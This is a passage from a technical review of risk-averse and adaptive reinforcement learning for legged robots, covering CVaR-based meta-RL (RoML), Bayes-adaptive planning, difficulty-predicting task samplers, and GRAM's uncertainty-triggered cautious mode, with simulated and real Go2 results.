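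Minimax regret is difficult to use because it requires knowing the best achievable return in every context. In his thesis, Rigter offers an approximation for small problems and corrects an earlier claim that it was exact under certain assumptions. PAIRED (Dennis et al., 2020) replaces the unknown best return with the return of a second agent. A third network designs environments where the second agent outperforms the first by as much as possible, and the first agent trains on them. The regret estimate becomes less accurate the further the second agent's return falls below the best achievable.

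### Protection against the wrong training distribution

CVaR has an equivalent definition, known as its dual form, that makes clear what kind of robustness it provides. Imagine an adversary who can reweight the training distribution, multiplying the probability of any context by up to $1/\alpha$, provided the probabilities still sum to 1. CVaR is the average return under the most harmful reweighting:

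$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(\pi) = \min_{\xi}\ \mathbb{E}_{c \sim p}\big[\xi(c)\,J(\pi,c)\big], \qquad 0 \le \xi(c) \le \tfrac{1}{\alpha}, \quad \mathbb{E}_{c\sim p}[\xi(c)] = 1.$$

At $\alpha = 0.2$, the adversary can raise the slippery floor's probability from 10% to 50%. At the threshold of $\alpha = 0.58$, it can raise the probability to about 17%, above which slow first has the better average. An engineer who doubts the training distribution, but thinks no context could be more than five times as common as assumed, could therefore choose $\alpha = 0.2$.

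Sharma, Harrison and colleagues (2019) argue in *Robust and Adaptive Planning under Model Uncertainty* that every such distribution is wrong, because there is one true system and the true distribution puts all its probability there. Greenberg and colleagues make a similar point in the slides for their paper, where they list the case of a single test task as a reason the average may not suffice.

The dual form also extends the lemma about transfer loss on a single real machine. Suppose training minimises the average transfer loss over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of contexts, and some policy loses at most $C$ on every context. The trained policy's average over its worst fraction is then also at most $C$. The adversary can raise the real machine's probability to $p(c^*)/\alpha$, and no loss is negative, so

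$$\ell(\pi, c^*)\ \le\ \frac{\alpha\, C}{p(c^*)} \qquad \text{if } p(c^*) \le \alpha.$$

At $\alpha = 1$ this is the earlier bound for average-case training, and at $\alpha = p(c^*)$ it is $C$, the guarantee of minimax regret. With 1,000 equally likely drones, $\alpha = 0.05$ reduces the multiplier from 1,000 to 50. But most algorithms apply CVaR to returns rather than losses, so they don't provide this guarantee. Getting the guarantee would require a good estimate of the best return on each machine, which RAPTOR's specialist teachers could supply.

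The adversary in this definition chooses the machine once, before the episode starts. The machine then stays the same, so a policy can still learn about it, unlike under rectangularity, where the adversary can choose again at every step. *Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) draws the same distinction for CVaR over whole trajectories, where the adversary has a single budget instead of a new one at each step.

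Memory can still lose its value if a controller recalculates the strict worst case as it goes. A hundred steps without a slip make the slippery floor very unlikely but don't rule it out, so the controller still plans for it. Sharma and colleagues raise this objection to combining robust MDPs with belief updates, since evidence that only changes probabilities doesn't change the worst case. Such evidence does affect CVaR, which depends on the probabilities. If the adversary has raised the slippery floor's probability to 50%, a single observation that is 99 times as likely on the grippy floor lowers it to 1%.

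### RoML: learning which machines are hard

Greenberg and colleagues applied CVaR to meta-RL on simulated robots. Their objective is

$$\max_\theta\ \text{CVaR}^{\alpha}_{c\sim p}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}[R \mid c, \pi_\theta]\,\Big],$$

where $R$ is the average return over the $K$ episodes that the policy spends on one machine. The expectation inside the brackets averages out luck, so the tail contains the machines with the lowest expected returns rather than the unluckiest runs. The policy can be that of any meta-RL algorithm. The experiments use VariBAD and PEARL, which infer the context from the policy's history.

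One obstacle in ordinary reinforcement learning does not apply here. Policy-gradient algorithms make an action more likely if the return after it exceeds a baseline, and less likely if it falls short. When the objective is an average, any baseline that doesn't depend on the policy's weights gives the right direction on average. Most modern algorithms use a critic, a network that predicts the return from each state, as the baseline because a well-chosen one greatly reduces noise.

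With CVaR over runs, the baseline can no longer be chosen freely. Suppose every return is positive and the baseline is zero. The algorithm keeps only the worst 5% of runs and makes them all more likely, because their returns are all above the baseline. The update can then point in the opposite direction to the one intended. The error arises because changing the policy changes the probability of the runs in the tail, so other runs must enter or some must leave to keep the tail at 5% of the total. Only a baseline equal to the return at the edge of the tail cancels this error. Greenberg and colleagues observe that researchers have had to either give up the critic or, as in EPOpt, accept a biased gradient.

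In meta-RL the tail consists of machines, and the simulator draws them in the same way whatever the policy does. Changing the policy therefore doesn't change the probability of any machine. Some machines do enter or leave the tail as their returns change, but equal amounts of probability move in each direction, and every machine at the edge has the same expected return. The exchange leaves the average unchanged to first order, so the gradient is

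$$\nabla_\theta\, \text{CVaR}_\alpha = \mathbb{E}_{c\sim p}\big[\,\nabla_\theta J(\pi_\theta,c)\ \big|\ J(\pi_\theta,c) \le q_\alpha\,\big],$$

where $q_\alpha$ is the expected return at the edge. This is the ordinary average gradient restricted to the hard machines, and it permits any critic. The proof assumes that the expected return varies continuously from one machine to the next.

The theorem leads to a simple algorithm, CVaR-ML. It draws a batch of machines, runs $M$ independent trials on each to estimate the policy's return, and trains on all the trials from the fraction of machines with the lowest estimated returns. Successful trials on a hard machine stay in the data, so the algorithm can reinforce what worked there. But Greenberg and colleagues used $M = 1$ in their experiments. With one trial per machine, choosing the worst machines is the same as choosing the worst trials, as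 in EPOpt, and the theorem no longer guarantees an unbiased gradient.

CVaR-ML also wastes data. At $\alpha = 0.05$ it discards 19 of every 20 trials, which multiplies the variance of its gradient by about 20. Greenberg and colleagues' main algorithm, RoML, avoids this by drawing hard machines more often in the first place. It needs a family of distributions over contexts that a few numbers $\phi$ describe, such as exponential distributions with different means. Each round then has these steps:

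1. RoML draws a batch of machines from the current distribution $D_\phi$, runs the policy on them, and trains it on every trial.
2. It estimates the return that marks the worst fraction $\alpha$ of the original distribution $D_{\phi_0}$. Because the batch over-represents hard machines, it weights each one by $D_{\phi_0}/D_\phi$ to correct for this.
3. It selects the worst 20% of the batch, or every machine below the mark from step 2 if there are more of these.
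4. It refits $\phi$ so that the distribution matches the selected machines, with the same weights, and draws the next batch from it.

This is the cross-entropy method, an established technique for simulating rare events. Repeating the steps moves the sampling towards hard machines. The mark in step 2 stops the sampling from narrowing to a single worst machine, because once most of the batch lies below the mark, the fit includes nearly the whole batch. When Greenberg and colleagues replaced the method with a simple adversarial sampler, the results were much worse.

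The family of distributions limits what RoML can find. If each distribution has a single peak and a robot struggles with both very light and very heavy loads, the sampler can concentrate on only one of the two. RoML is also better suited to parameters such as mass, where similar values cause similar difficulty, than to a list of unrelated machines.

### What RoML achieved

In a small navigation test, an agent had to reach a target by either a short route over a slippery bridge or a longer, safe one. Rain, which the agent couldn't observe directly, made its movements on the bridge erratic. VariBAD learned to try the bridge and risk an occasional fall. With $\alpha = 0.01$, both RoML and CVaR-ML learned to take the long route, and RoML's average return remained competitive. Rain affected the agent only on the bridge, so an agent that avoided the bridge couldn't find out whether it was raining,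 like the robot whose slow gait reveals nothing.

The main tests used simulated bodies that run or walk: the half-cheetah, a humanoid and a four-legged "ant". The target velocity or position, the mass, or several physical parameters varied between tasks. Greenberg and colleagues trained each method 30 times with $\alpha = 0.05$ and tested it on 1,000 tasks. They kept the settings that the designers of VariBAD and PEARL had chosen. CVaR improved in all 18 comparisons, of which these are a selection:

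| Body and what varied | Base algorithm | CVaR, base | CVaR, with RoML |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah, mass | VariBAD | 1072 | 1259 |
| Half-cheetah, mass | PEARL | 1115 | 1186 |
| Humanoid, mass | VariBAD | 1283 | 1378 |
| Ant, mass | VariBAD | 1370 | 1385 |
| Half-cheetah, ten parameters | PEARL | 1140 | 1141 |

All 18 comparisons show an improvement, which is unlikely to be chance, but the size of the gain varies widely. It is about 17% in the first row and 1% for the ant. The difference in the last row is not meaningful, because the standard deviation across training runs was about 30. One likely reason for the small gains is that an adaptive policy may already control the hard machines nearly as well as possible, which leaves little for a different objective to improve.

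Where RoML helped, it sometimes visibly changed the behaviour, as when the humanoid learned to lean forward when it was heavy so that gravity pulled it along. When ten parameters varied, the sampler concentrated on those that affected the return most, which matters for simulators with dozens of parameters. The average return also rose in five of the 18 comparisons, perhaps because training on hard machines also helped the policy on the others.

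CVaR-ML failed to learn on the half-cheetah, scoring 38 when the mass varied. Greenberg and colleagues suspect that it discarded too many trials from each batch. PAIRED scored 438 on the same test, but it wasn't designed for meta-RL, so its score is weak evidence about minimax regret as an objective.

All of these tests took place in simulation, on tasks from the training distribution. They show that RoML improves performance in the tail of that distribution, but not whether a real robot would benefit.

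### Planning with a belief and an aversion to risk

RoML doesn't guarantee that the network it trains will explore well. For small problems, a planner can instead apply CVaR to a Bayes-adaptive MDP, whose state includes the agent's belief about which system it faces. The planner can then compute when testing the system is worth the risk.

Sharma and colleagues frame the problem as a game over a finite list of candidate systems. The adversary reweights the prior within the limits that CVaR allows, chance draws a system from the reweighted prior, and the agent acts on that system with a policy that uses the whole history of interaction. Their algorithm, RAMCP, alternates between searching a tree of possible futures to improve the agent's policy and solving a small linear program to find the prior that hurts this policy most. The adversary's choice can jump back and forth between systems, so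 each player responds to the other's average play so far. They prove that one version of RAMCP converges to an optimal policy. A faster version, which lacks a convergence proof, gave similar results.

They tested it on a simulated patient whose health ran from 0 (death) to 19 and started at 3. The planner chose among three treatments, and there were 15 possible ways the patient might respond. The prior gave the first a probability of 25% and each of the others about 5%. A planner that maximised the average did best when the prior was right, but its results worsened rapidly as the true distribution moved away from it. At $\alpha = 0.2$ the plan was much less sensitive to errors in the prior but did worse when the prior was right. At $\alpha = 0.6$ it gained some protection and did only slightly worse when the prior was right.

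RAMCP averages out luck within each system, as RoML's objective does. Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2021), in *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning*, apply CVaR to the total return of a single run, so that their planner avoids both bad systems and bad luck. They prove that this is equivalent to giving the adversary a single budget for both. If $\delta$ is the factor by which it raises the probability of a system and $\xi_1, \dots, \xi_H$ are the factors for each transition along a run, then

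$$\delta\;\xi_1\,\xi_2 \cdots \xi_H\ \le\ \frac{1}{\alpha}.$$

At $\alpha = 0.1$, for example, the adversary could make the slippery floor five times as likely and one slip twice as likely. This comes closer to protecting a robot on its first run, when it can tolerate neither a weak motor nor an unlucky stumble.

Rigter and colleagues' betting game shows how caution can suppress learning. A player starts with 10 units of money and can bet up to 10 in each of six rounds. The chance of winning is unknown but probably high, with an expected value of 10/11 before the first bet. A planner that maximised the average outcome finished with a mean of 59.4, but only 17.1 over its worst fifth of runs. With $\alpha = 0.2$, the risk-averse planner raised the mean of the worst fifth to 20.1, but its overall mean was 46.8. With $\alpha = 0.03$, it finished with almost exactly 10, which means it hardly bet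 at all.

That last result follows from the prior. A first bet loses with probability 1/11, or about 9%, so the worst 3% of runs would all begin with a loss. After a loss, the expected chance of winning falls to about 45%, which makes it hard to win the money back. At this level of caution, even the smallest bet is not worth making, although it would be very informative and most games strongly favour the player.

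In a driving problem with uncertain travel times, the most cautious planner raised the average return over the worst 3% of runs from 5.6 to 23.5, but the overall average fell from 50.2 to 29.6. It also took 256 seconds of computation per journey, compared with 74 for the planner that maximised the average, even though each journey had at most ten decisions. The number of possible histories grows exponentially with the length of a run. Rigter and colleagues suggest using neural networks for larger problems, but the problems in their experiments are far smaller than controlling a legged robot.

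These planners treat damage as a low reward, so the designer must still decide how many metres of progress would offset a broken leg. *Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety* (2026) instead gives each task a separate safety constraint, such as avoiding collisions. The policy can violate these constraints during training because it happens in a simulator, but the method aims to satisfy them at test time.

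### Predicting difficulty instead of measuring it

Finding hard machines by running the policy on every candidate takes a lot of computation, especially in meta-RL, where the policy may need several episodes to adapt to each machine. *Model Predictive Task Sampling for Efficient and Robust Adaptation* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) trains a small network to predict, from a machine's physical parameters, how badly the policy will do after adapting to it. The network learns from trials already run during training. In each round, the program draws a large pool of candidates, ranks them by predicted difficulty plus a bonus for uncertainty, and runs the policy only on those at the top. The bonus makes the program try unfamiliar machines as well as known hard ones.

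The predictions were only roughly right. For a simulated spacecraft lander with varying engine strength, their correlation with actual difficulty peaked above 0.6 and then settled near 0.3. Even so, the lander did more than 20% better on its worst tenth of cases than with uniform sampling. The policy used plain domain randomization, with no adaptation phase. Evaluating all the candidates and training on the worst half did worse than uniform sampling, even on the hardest cases. Wang and colleagues think this method spends too much training on settings no policy could manage, the same weakness Greenberg and colleagues see in max-min.

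For meta-RL, Wang and colleagues report gains of over 20% in the worst tenth of tasks on every benchmark that used MAML. *Bridging Risk Approximation Gaps in Model Predictive Task Sampling via In-Context Modeling* (Wen, Tao and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with some of the same researchers, reports weaker results for the same sampler. It improved the half-cheetah's return over the worst tenth of tasks from −209.9 to −184.0, about 12%, but did slightly worse than uniform sampling on a reaching task (−33.2 against −31.1).

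Wen and colleagues attribute part of the problem to a delay. The predictor learns how hard each machine was for the current policy, but the program uses its predictions to choose machines for the updated policy, and the update may have changed the ranking. Their bound on the prediction error contains a term that grows with the size of the policy update, and more data can't remove it. They therefore use a network that predicts the difficulty after the update from the most recent results. On a two-legged walker that had to match different speeds, the average over the worst tenth rose from −27.9 to −1.5, although the standard error of the first figure was 19. Training took 8% longer than with uniform sampling.

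The same principle can improve the component that models the machine. *Distributionally robust minimization in meta-learning for system identification* (2025) applies CVaR to networks that learn to model an unfamiliar system from its data, training them on the datasets where their predictions are worst.

### Machines that training never included

Reweighting multiplies the probability of a context, so a context with zero probability stays at zero. If training never included friction below 0.1, no value of $\alpha$ prepares the policy for a floor with friction 0.05. Protection is also weak for very rare contexts. At $\alpha = 0.05$, the adversary can raise a probability of one in a million only to one in 50,000, which would hardly affect the policy.

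Wang and colleagues trained the lander with engine strengths from 4 to 20, then tested it outside that range, from 1 to 4 and from 20 to 23. All the methods performed poorly in the hardest of these cases, although predictive sampling did best. Concentrating training on the weakest engines probably helps with slightly weaker ones, just as domain randomization sometimes helps with unfamiliar machines, but CVaR offers no guarantee outside the training range.

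Rigter and colleagues' adversary can go a little further because it also changes the probabilities of transitions. If slips occur at random in the simulator, it can make them cluster late in a run, as if the floor had become slippery halfway through. But it can only raise the probability of transitions the simulator already allows. Many physics simulators are deterministic once the context and starting state are fixed, which leaves it no transition probabilities to change.

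An engineer can widen the training range, which harms a policy with memory less than a fixed one. But a wider range changes which machines make up the worst 5%. If the new machines are extreme, training concentrates on them and may neglect moderately hard ones that the real robot is more likely to resemble. Widening doesn't help with effects that no parameter controls. For those, the robot needs a way to fall back on cautious behaviour when its observations match no machine from training.

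## Combining them at run time: adapt when the machine is recognised, play safe when it is not

Suppose the robot from the two-floor example meets a third floor that its simulator never produced. The slow gait earns 5 per step there, as on the grippy floor, but the fast gait earns −20, as on the slippery one. A robot that starts slowly and then adapts earns 5 on its first step, mistakes the floor for the grippy one and walks fast for the other nine steps, for a total of −175. A robot that always walks slowly earns 50. If the adaptive robot returns to the slow gait after its first slip and stays with it, it earns 25.

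A robot that falls back like this scores 25 points less than one that always walks slowly, however long the walk, while one that commits to the fast gait falls another 25 points behind with every step. On the grippy floor nothing surprising happens, so a robot that is ready to fall back still scores 95.

Tracking a belief by Bayes' rule doesn't make the robot play safe on an unfamiliar floor. The rule divides probability among the listed floors, and neither can give a reward of 5 for a slow step and then −20 for a fast one, so the calculation becomes zero divided by zero. If the rewards were noisy, the rule would give an answer, but it would only favour the listed floor that fits less badly. Playing safe therefore requires a separate measure of how unfamiliar the robot's recent experience is, and a cautious behaviour learned in training. Even these can't prevent the first slip, because until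 then the third floor looks exactly like a grippy one.

### GRAM: an adaptive policy with a reserved cautious mode

Queeney and colleagues built both parts into GRAM. The adaptive part, like RMA, uses teacher-student training with an eight-number encoding of the context. The student estimates this encoding from the last 16 time steps, about a third of a second.

In GRAM, the student is an epistemic neural network, a design from Osband, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *Epistemic Neural Networks*. They were concerned with a gap in what ordinary networks report. If a network gives a drawing a 50% chance of being a rabbit and 50% of being a duck, people may really disagree about the drawing, or the network may have trained on too few drawings like it. More data would remove only the second kind of uncertainty. A common way to measure that kind is to train several networks and see how far their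 answers differ, which is expensive for large networks. Osband and colleagues get a similar effect from a small addition called an epinet:

$$\phi(h,\xi) = \phi_{\text{base}}(h) + \phi_{\text{learn}}(\tilde h,\xi) + \phi_{\text{prior}}(\tilde h,\xi).$$

In GRAM, $h$ is the recent history, $\tilde h$ is the same history together with some of the base network's internal values, and $\xi$ is a list of eight random numbers. The prior part has fixed random weights. Training adjusts the other two parts so that the sum is correct for any $\xi$. On familiar histories, the learnable part therefore has to cancel the variation that the prior part introduces. It isn't trained to do this on unfamiliar histories, so the output there tends to change with $\xi$.

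At each step GRAM draws eight values of $\xi$ and computes the mean estimate $\hat\mu_t$ and its total variance $v_t$. It then passes the policy a blend:

$$\hat z_t = \alpha_t\,\hat\mu_t + (1-\alpha_t)\,z_{\text{rob}}, \qquad \alpha_t = \exp\!\big(-\beta\,\max(v_t-\delta,\,0)\big).$$

Here $z_{\text{rob}}$ is a list of eight zeros, which Queeney and colleagues reserve for cautious behaviour. While the variance is below $\delta$, $\alpha_t$ is 1 and the policy uses the estimate unchanged. As the variance rises above $\delta$, the policy's input moves towards $z_{\text{rob}}$.

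Queeney and colleagues use histories from the training range to set $\delta$ at the variance that 90% of them stay below, and choose $\beta$ so that $\alpha_t$ is 0.01 at the variance that 99% stay below. Halfway between those levels, $\alpha_t$ is 0.1. This calibration causes some false alarms, because 1% of familiar histories exceed the higher level. At 50 decisions a second, a robot whose physics is within the training range would rely almost entirely on the cautious mode for about one decision every two seconds.

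The policy also has to learn how to act well when it receives $z_{\text{rob}}$. The simulator runs many copies of the robot in parallel. In some, the policy receives the encoding of the true context and trains in the ordinary way. In the others, it receives $z_{\text{rob}}$ while an adversary pushes the robot's body forwards, backwards or sideways 5% of the time. The adversary learns which direction does the most harm, and its pushes grow stronger during training until each changes the robot's speed by up to a metre per second. The copies swap roles at every training iteration, so a single run can contain both kinds of experience.

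### Results in simulation

Queeney and colleagues tested GRAM on the Unitree Go2, a commercial four-legged robot. They trained the controllers on flat, solid ground while varying friction, motor strength, joint-angle errors and the load on the body (−1 to 3 kilograms). They scored each controller from 0 to 1 on how well it followed speed commands.

The tests slightly out of range added 6 kilograms, a 5-degree slope, 5 centimetres of unevenness or a frozen hip joint. The tests far out of range raised these to 9 kilograms, 10 degrees and 10 centimetres, and froze a joint chosen at random. The last three rows of the table are altered versions of GRAM.

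| Controller | In range | Slightly out | Far out |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| Robust training alone | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| Adaptive (teacher-student) alone | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.42 |
| Domain randomization | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.43 |
| Joint training, no blending formula | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Blending, but each run keeps one role | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.46 |
| Two separate policies and a switch | 0.94 | 0.74 | 0.41 |

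Robust training alone scores 0.07 lower than the adaptive policy in range and 0.17 higher far out of range. GRAM comes within 0.02 of the better of the two in both cases. This is close to its designers' goal of a single controller that gives up very little in familiar conditions and still performs well in unfamiliar ones.

The altered versions raise doubts about why GRAM works, though. Joint training without the blending formula scores 0.55 far out of range, which accounts for 0.13 of GRAM's 0.16 lead over the adaptive policy. The formula raises that score by 0.03 and lowers the score in each of the other columns by 0.01, but the reported uncertainties are 0.01 or 0.02 for most of these figures. Keeping each simulated run in a single role does much more damage than removing the formula, lowering the score far out of range to 0.46. Swapping roles during a run probably forces the adaptive behaviour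 to take over from awkward positions in which the adversary has left the robot, so it learns to recover too.

In the last row, adding a detector of unfamiliar machines to two good policies wasn't enough. This version switches to a fully robust policy when the uncertainty passes a threshold. With a reliable switch, it should have scored close to 0.59 far out of range, but it scored 0.41, no better than the adaptive policy by itself. Perhaps the uncertainty passed the threshold too rarely, since in GRAM $\alpha_t$ stayed moderate on average even far out of range and fell low only at certain moments. Or perhaps changing between two separately trained gaits in mid-stride destabilised the robot.

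In another experiment, Queeney and colleagues varied only the training range, testing every method with a 9-kilogram load after training on loads of up to 3 kilograms and again after training on loads of up to 9. The robust policy beat the adaptive one after the narrower training, but it was too cautious after the wider training, when the adaptive policy did best. GRAM did about as well as the better method each time, because the variance was high for a heavy load only when training had excluded such loads.

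The reversal means that how robust and adaptive policies compare depends heavily on what the engineer put in the simulator, even for the same robot carrying the same weight. It also supports defenders of estimators, who reply that the engineer should widen the range. But this only works if the engineer anticipates heavy loads, and GRAM is meant for cases where nobody did.

### Results on the real robot

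Queeney and colleagues then had the real robot walk 6 metres at a commanded speed of 1 metre per second. They ran five trials each of GRAM, the robust policy and the adaptive policy in each of seven conditions, 105 in all.

In the four easier conditions (the unmodified robot on flat ground, a frozen hip joint, and gentle slopes up and down), every controller reached the goal every time. GRAM took 8.2 seconds on average, the robust policy 8.7 and the adaptive policy 9.4. The adaptive policy was the slowest even with the unmodified robot on flat ground, although it had performed best within its training range in simulation. Queeney and colleagues attribute this to the reality gap, which suggests that even the unmodified robot was somewhat unlike anything in the narrow training range.

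| Harder condition | GRAM | Robust | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9-kilogram payload | 5/5 | 5/5 | 0/5 |
| Slippery surface | 5/5 | 3/5 | 2/5 |
| Ramp onto foam | 5/5 | 4/5 | 0/5 |
| Total | 15/15 | 12/15 | 2/15 |

Many of the adaptive policy's failures happened when the surface changed during a trial, for instance as the robot first stepped onto the foam. The robust policy failed three times because it walked cautiously, with its legs wide apart, and got stuck. Training against the adversary's pushes did not discourage this kind of failure.

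The adaptive policy was clearly worse than the others in these conditions. The evidence that GRAM beats plain robust training is much weaker. Those two controllers failed three times in 30 trials, all with the robust policy. If they were equally reliable, three failures would all occur with the robust policy about 11% of the time. The hardware trials also left out joint training without the blending formula, so they can't show whether the formula helped on the real robot.

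These results all come from one model of robot and one kind of adversary. A sudden push is perhaps a fair stand-in for a heavy load or a slip, which also disturb the robot's motion. Queeney and colleagues acknowledge that performance out of range depends on how well the adversarial training captures the worst unfamiliar conditions, and that the method may still fail in extreme ones.

### Whether the variance reveals an unfamiliar machine

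No theorem guarantees that GRAM's variance will be high whenever the machine is out of range. Training lowers the variance on familiar histories but does not control it elsewhere, so a network could easily extrapolate to nearly the same wrong answer for every $\xi$.

In *Robustness of Epinets against Distributional Shifts*, Lu, Osband and colleagues (2022) tested this weakness on photographs. They took a network that had learned to sort images into a fixed list of categories and showed it pictures of things that belonged to none of them. Ideally, it would have been much less confident about these. With the epinet, the network's confidence separated unfamiliar pictures from familiar ones only slightly better than random guessing. An ordinary network and an ensemble of up to 30 networks were more confident about the unfamiliar pictures than about the familiar ones. Lu and colleagues, several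 of whom helped invent the epinet, call it "far from the complete solution".

The test isn't quite the right one for GRAM. It measured the probability the network assigned to its top category, whereas GRAM measures how much the network's output changes with $\xi$. GRAM's input is also a third of a second of joint movements, which is very different from a photograph. But the result is still a good reason not to assume the detector works. Lu and colleagues think such networks need to learn during training that unfamiliar inputs exist, perhaps from deliberately altered examples.

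A later system does roughly that for cameras. In *PROOF*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a Go2 to climb and jump using a depth camera, and to walk by feel when the images are bad. During training, they sometimes corrupted the images and replaced the policy's description of the terrain with zeros, so the policy learned to walk without sight. A separate part of the network, the gate, learned from these labelled examples when to block the camera input.

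Wang and colleagues avoided a gradual blend like GRAM's. Their policy had been trained only with the full description or zeros, so a half-strength description would have been an unfamiliar input. GRAM's blend may have a milder form of this problem. Its encoder's output starts near zero and moves away during training, so the policy probably receives some intermediate values early on, but it isn't trained specifically on the mixtures it receives later.

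In simulation with badly corrupted images, a robot that had never trained without sight failed on every kind of terrain. With some training without sight, but no gate or uncertainty estimate, it succeeded 73% to 96% of the time, depending on the terrain. The full system reached 95% to 100%. As with GRAM, most of the improvement came from training the fallback behaviour. Detection then removed most of the remaining failures, a better result than the blending formula achieved.

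The detector's task was easier, however, because the corruptions in that test were stronger versions of the ones in training, although the gate also rejected two patterns that it had not trained on. A robot with a bad camera can also rely on its working joint sensors, whereas a robot with unfamiliar physics has no equally sound source of information. Even here, the estimated uncertainty was ambiguous, because it can also be high when the robot briefly lacks information about a familiar situation. It rose sharply when the robot was in the air above a gap, with nothing wrong with the camera, because the edge had passed out of view.

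### More than one level of caution

GRAM has a single cautious mode, but a robot that is unsure which of several familiar machines it is needs only enough caution to cover those. *Robust Policy Learning over Multiple Uncertainty Sets* (Xie, Sodhani and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an arm that has to put a peg into one of two boxes. The nearer box takes only small pegs and the farther one takes any size. The arm can learn the strength of its motors within a few movements, but it can't learn the size of the peg without trying to insert it.

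SIRSA trains several networks to estimate the context from the history. The average and spread of their estimates define a set of plausible contexts, which the method updates at every step. The policy receives this set and maximises CVaR over it. Once the arm has moved a little, the set is narrow for motor strength but still wide for peg size, so the policy should choose the farther box without moving overcautiously. As in robust MDPs, a smaller uncertainty set makes the policy less cautious, but here the set shrinks during a single run as evidence comes in.

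Han and Feng (2026), in *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation*, add a safety limit to the same idea. Their policy must keep an expected cost, such as time spent in hazardous areas, below a threshold $d$. The policy estimates the context from real observations, and a second network predicts the whole distribution of future costs. At first, the policy evaluates each action by its average cost over only the worst outcomes. As observations accumulate, the average includes more of the ordinary outcomes, which makes the policy less cautious.

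Their main theorem says how much caution is enough. If $\epsilon(N)$ is the expected error in the context estimate after $N$ real observations and $L$ measures how sharply the cost changes with that estimate, a policy that ignores risk satisfies

$$\text{expected cost} \le d + L\,\epsilon(N).$$

The limit therefore holds if the extra caution lowers the cost by at least $L\,\epsilon(N)$. Han and Feng also prove that some level of caution achieves this, but only once $N$ has passed a minimum, so the proof doesn't cover the first movements. They assume that the real system falls inside the training distribution, so the guarantee applies to a familiar machine that the policy has not identified yet, but not to the third floor.

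Han and Feng did test simulated systems further out. In a navigation task with a cost limit of 10, their method had an average cost of 8.9 and a reward of 49.6. Domain randomization had a higher reward, 83.2, but its cost was 35.9. When Han and Feng removed the extra caution from their method, the cost started above the limit and fell as the estimate improved. They also tested a robust baseline trained against an adversary that tampered with sensor readings. This was the wrong kind of disturbance for the task, and the resulting policy was overcautious but still unsafe, with a reward of 12.9 and a cost of 24.1.

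### Choosing the level by trial

A robot could also try out several levels of robustness and keep the one that works. Ajay, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Distributionally Adaptive Meta Reinforcement Learning*, train a separate meta-RL policy for each of a series of levels $\epsilon_1 = 0 < \epsilon_2 < \dots < \epsilon_M$:

$$\min_{\pi}\ \max_{q:\,D(p\,\|\,q)\le\epsilon_i}\ \mathbb{E}_{c\sim q}\big[\ell(\pi,c)\big].$$

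The adversary replaces the training distribution $p$ with the most harmful distribution $q$ within a distance $\epsilon_i$, and the policy minimises its average transfer loss under $q$. The first policy is trained with ordinary meta-RL, and later ones are trained for increasingly large shifts.

If $q$ could only reweight the training contexts, then, as with CVaR, a context with zero probability would stay at zero. Ajay and colleagues avoid this with a network that learns to turn a short random vector into a reward rule or a transition rule like those in training. The adversary then moves towards unusual vectors, which the network turns into tasks that were not in training. For example, when all the training targets lay inside a circle, the network generated targets outside it. It may not extrapolate as sensibly to unfamiliar friction or a bent leg.

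Robustness here means exploring more widely as the expected shift grows, rather than adopting a cautious gait. A worked example from the paper's theory shows how preparing for the wrong size of shift slows a search. Suppose a robot has to find a hidden target among 1,000 places, checks one place per attempt, and trained mostly on 100 of them. If the target is outside those 100 with probability 10%, the best search needs 360 attempts on average. Searches designed for a probability of 50% or about 1.2% both need 480, so overestimating the shift can slow the search as much as underestimating it. A search that never leaves the familiar 100 places may never find the target.

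On the real task, the method repeatedly picks a policy, runs it for a complete adaptation period, and records the return, tending to choose the policies that have done well so far. Ajay and colleagues allowed 250 such periods. Across four simulated problems, the method matched or beat three ordinary meta-RL methods that used the same number of periods for further training, and its lead grew with the size of the shift. Choosing the level by trial also beat fixing a middle level or the highest one beforehand. Only one of the four problems, moving through wind, involved a change in dynamics, while the other three moved a target.

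This selection rule judges each policy by its actual returns, so it doesn't depend on a variance being high at the right moment. But it is slow: with runs of 20 seconds, 250 periods would take at least 83 minutes, and the robot would spend many of those periods under unsuitable policies. *Soft Switching Expert Policies for Controlling Systems with Uncertain Parameters* (Ikemoto, 2025) proposes a faster form of selection, which trains one policy for each of several parameter settings and continually adjusts the mixture on the real system from what it observes. However, the mixture contains no behaviour prepared for an unfamiliar setting.

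### When caution is the wrong response

Every method that falls back assumes that the fallback is safe on a machine it has not seen. The purely robust policy in the Go2 trials got stuck because of its cautious gait, and the failure can be worse on a humanoid robot. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) studies a monitor that predicts whether an emergency stop would succeed. The monitor worked well when the experimenters changed the joint damping or the strength of the motor response, but it was much less reliable when they raised ground friction beyond the usual range. The feet could no longer slip a little as the robot braked, so the stop tipped the robot over.

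*Active Reachability Learning for Humanoid Recoverability Monitoring* (2026) describes a monitor that hands control to a balancing policy when it predicts that the robot can't recover or when its uncertainty is high. It reduced falls in simulation. The expectation that it will do even better on a real robot assumes that the hardware lies well within the range of the randomized simulator, but a fallback is supposed to work without that assumption.

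Danesh, Wabartha and colleagues (2025) use the uncertainty before the robot leaves the simulator. In *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation*, they train several networks to predict returns and treat disagreement between them as a sign of unfamiliar conditions. They widen the randomization step by step and train further where the disagreement is high. A false alarm at this stage wastes only computation, but the method can explore only conditions the simulator can produce.

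LocoFormer is the strongest evidence that keeping a cautious mode in reserve may be unnecessary. When Liu and colleagues strapped stilts to a robot's legs, making them longer in proportion to its body than any in training, it began to swing its thighs much further after seven or eight seconds, and then walked well. After they cut off a robot's lower legs, it learned within tens of seconds to walk on its knees. The adaptive policy that Queeney and colleagues compared with GRAM scored 0.42 far outside its training range, but that range was narrow and the policy had only a third of a second of history, so the score doesn't show how well a policy with a long memory and 100,000 training robots can do.

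The two approaches also differ during those seconds. A robot on stilts can stumble until it finds a gait, provided it survives that long. GRAM's joint training is meant for a robot that steps onto foam with 9 kilograms on its back and has to stay upright on the next step.

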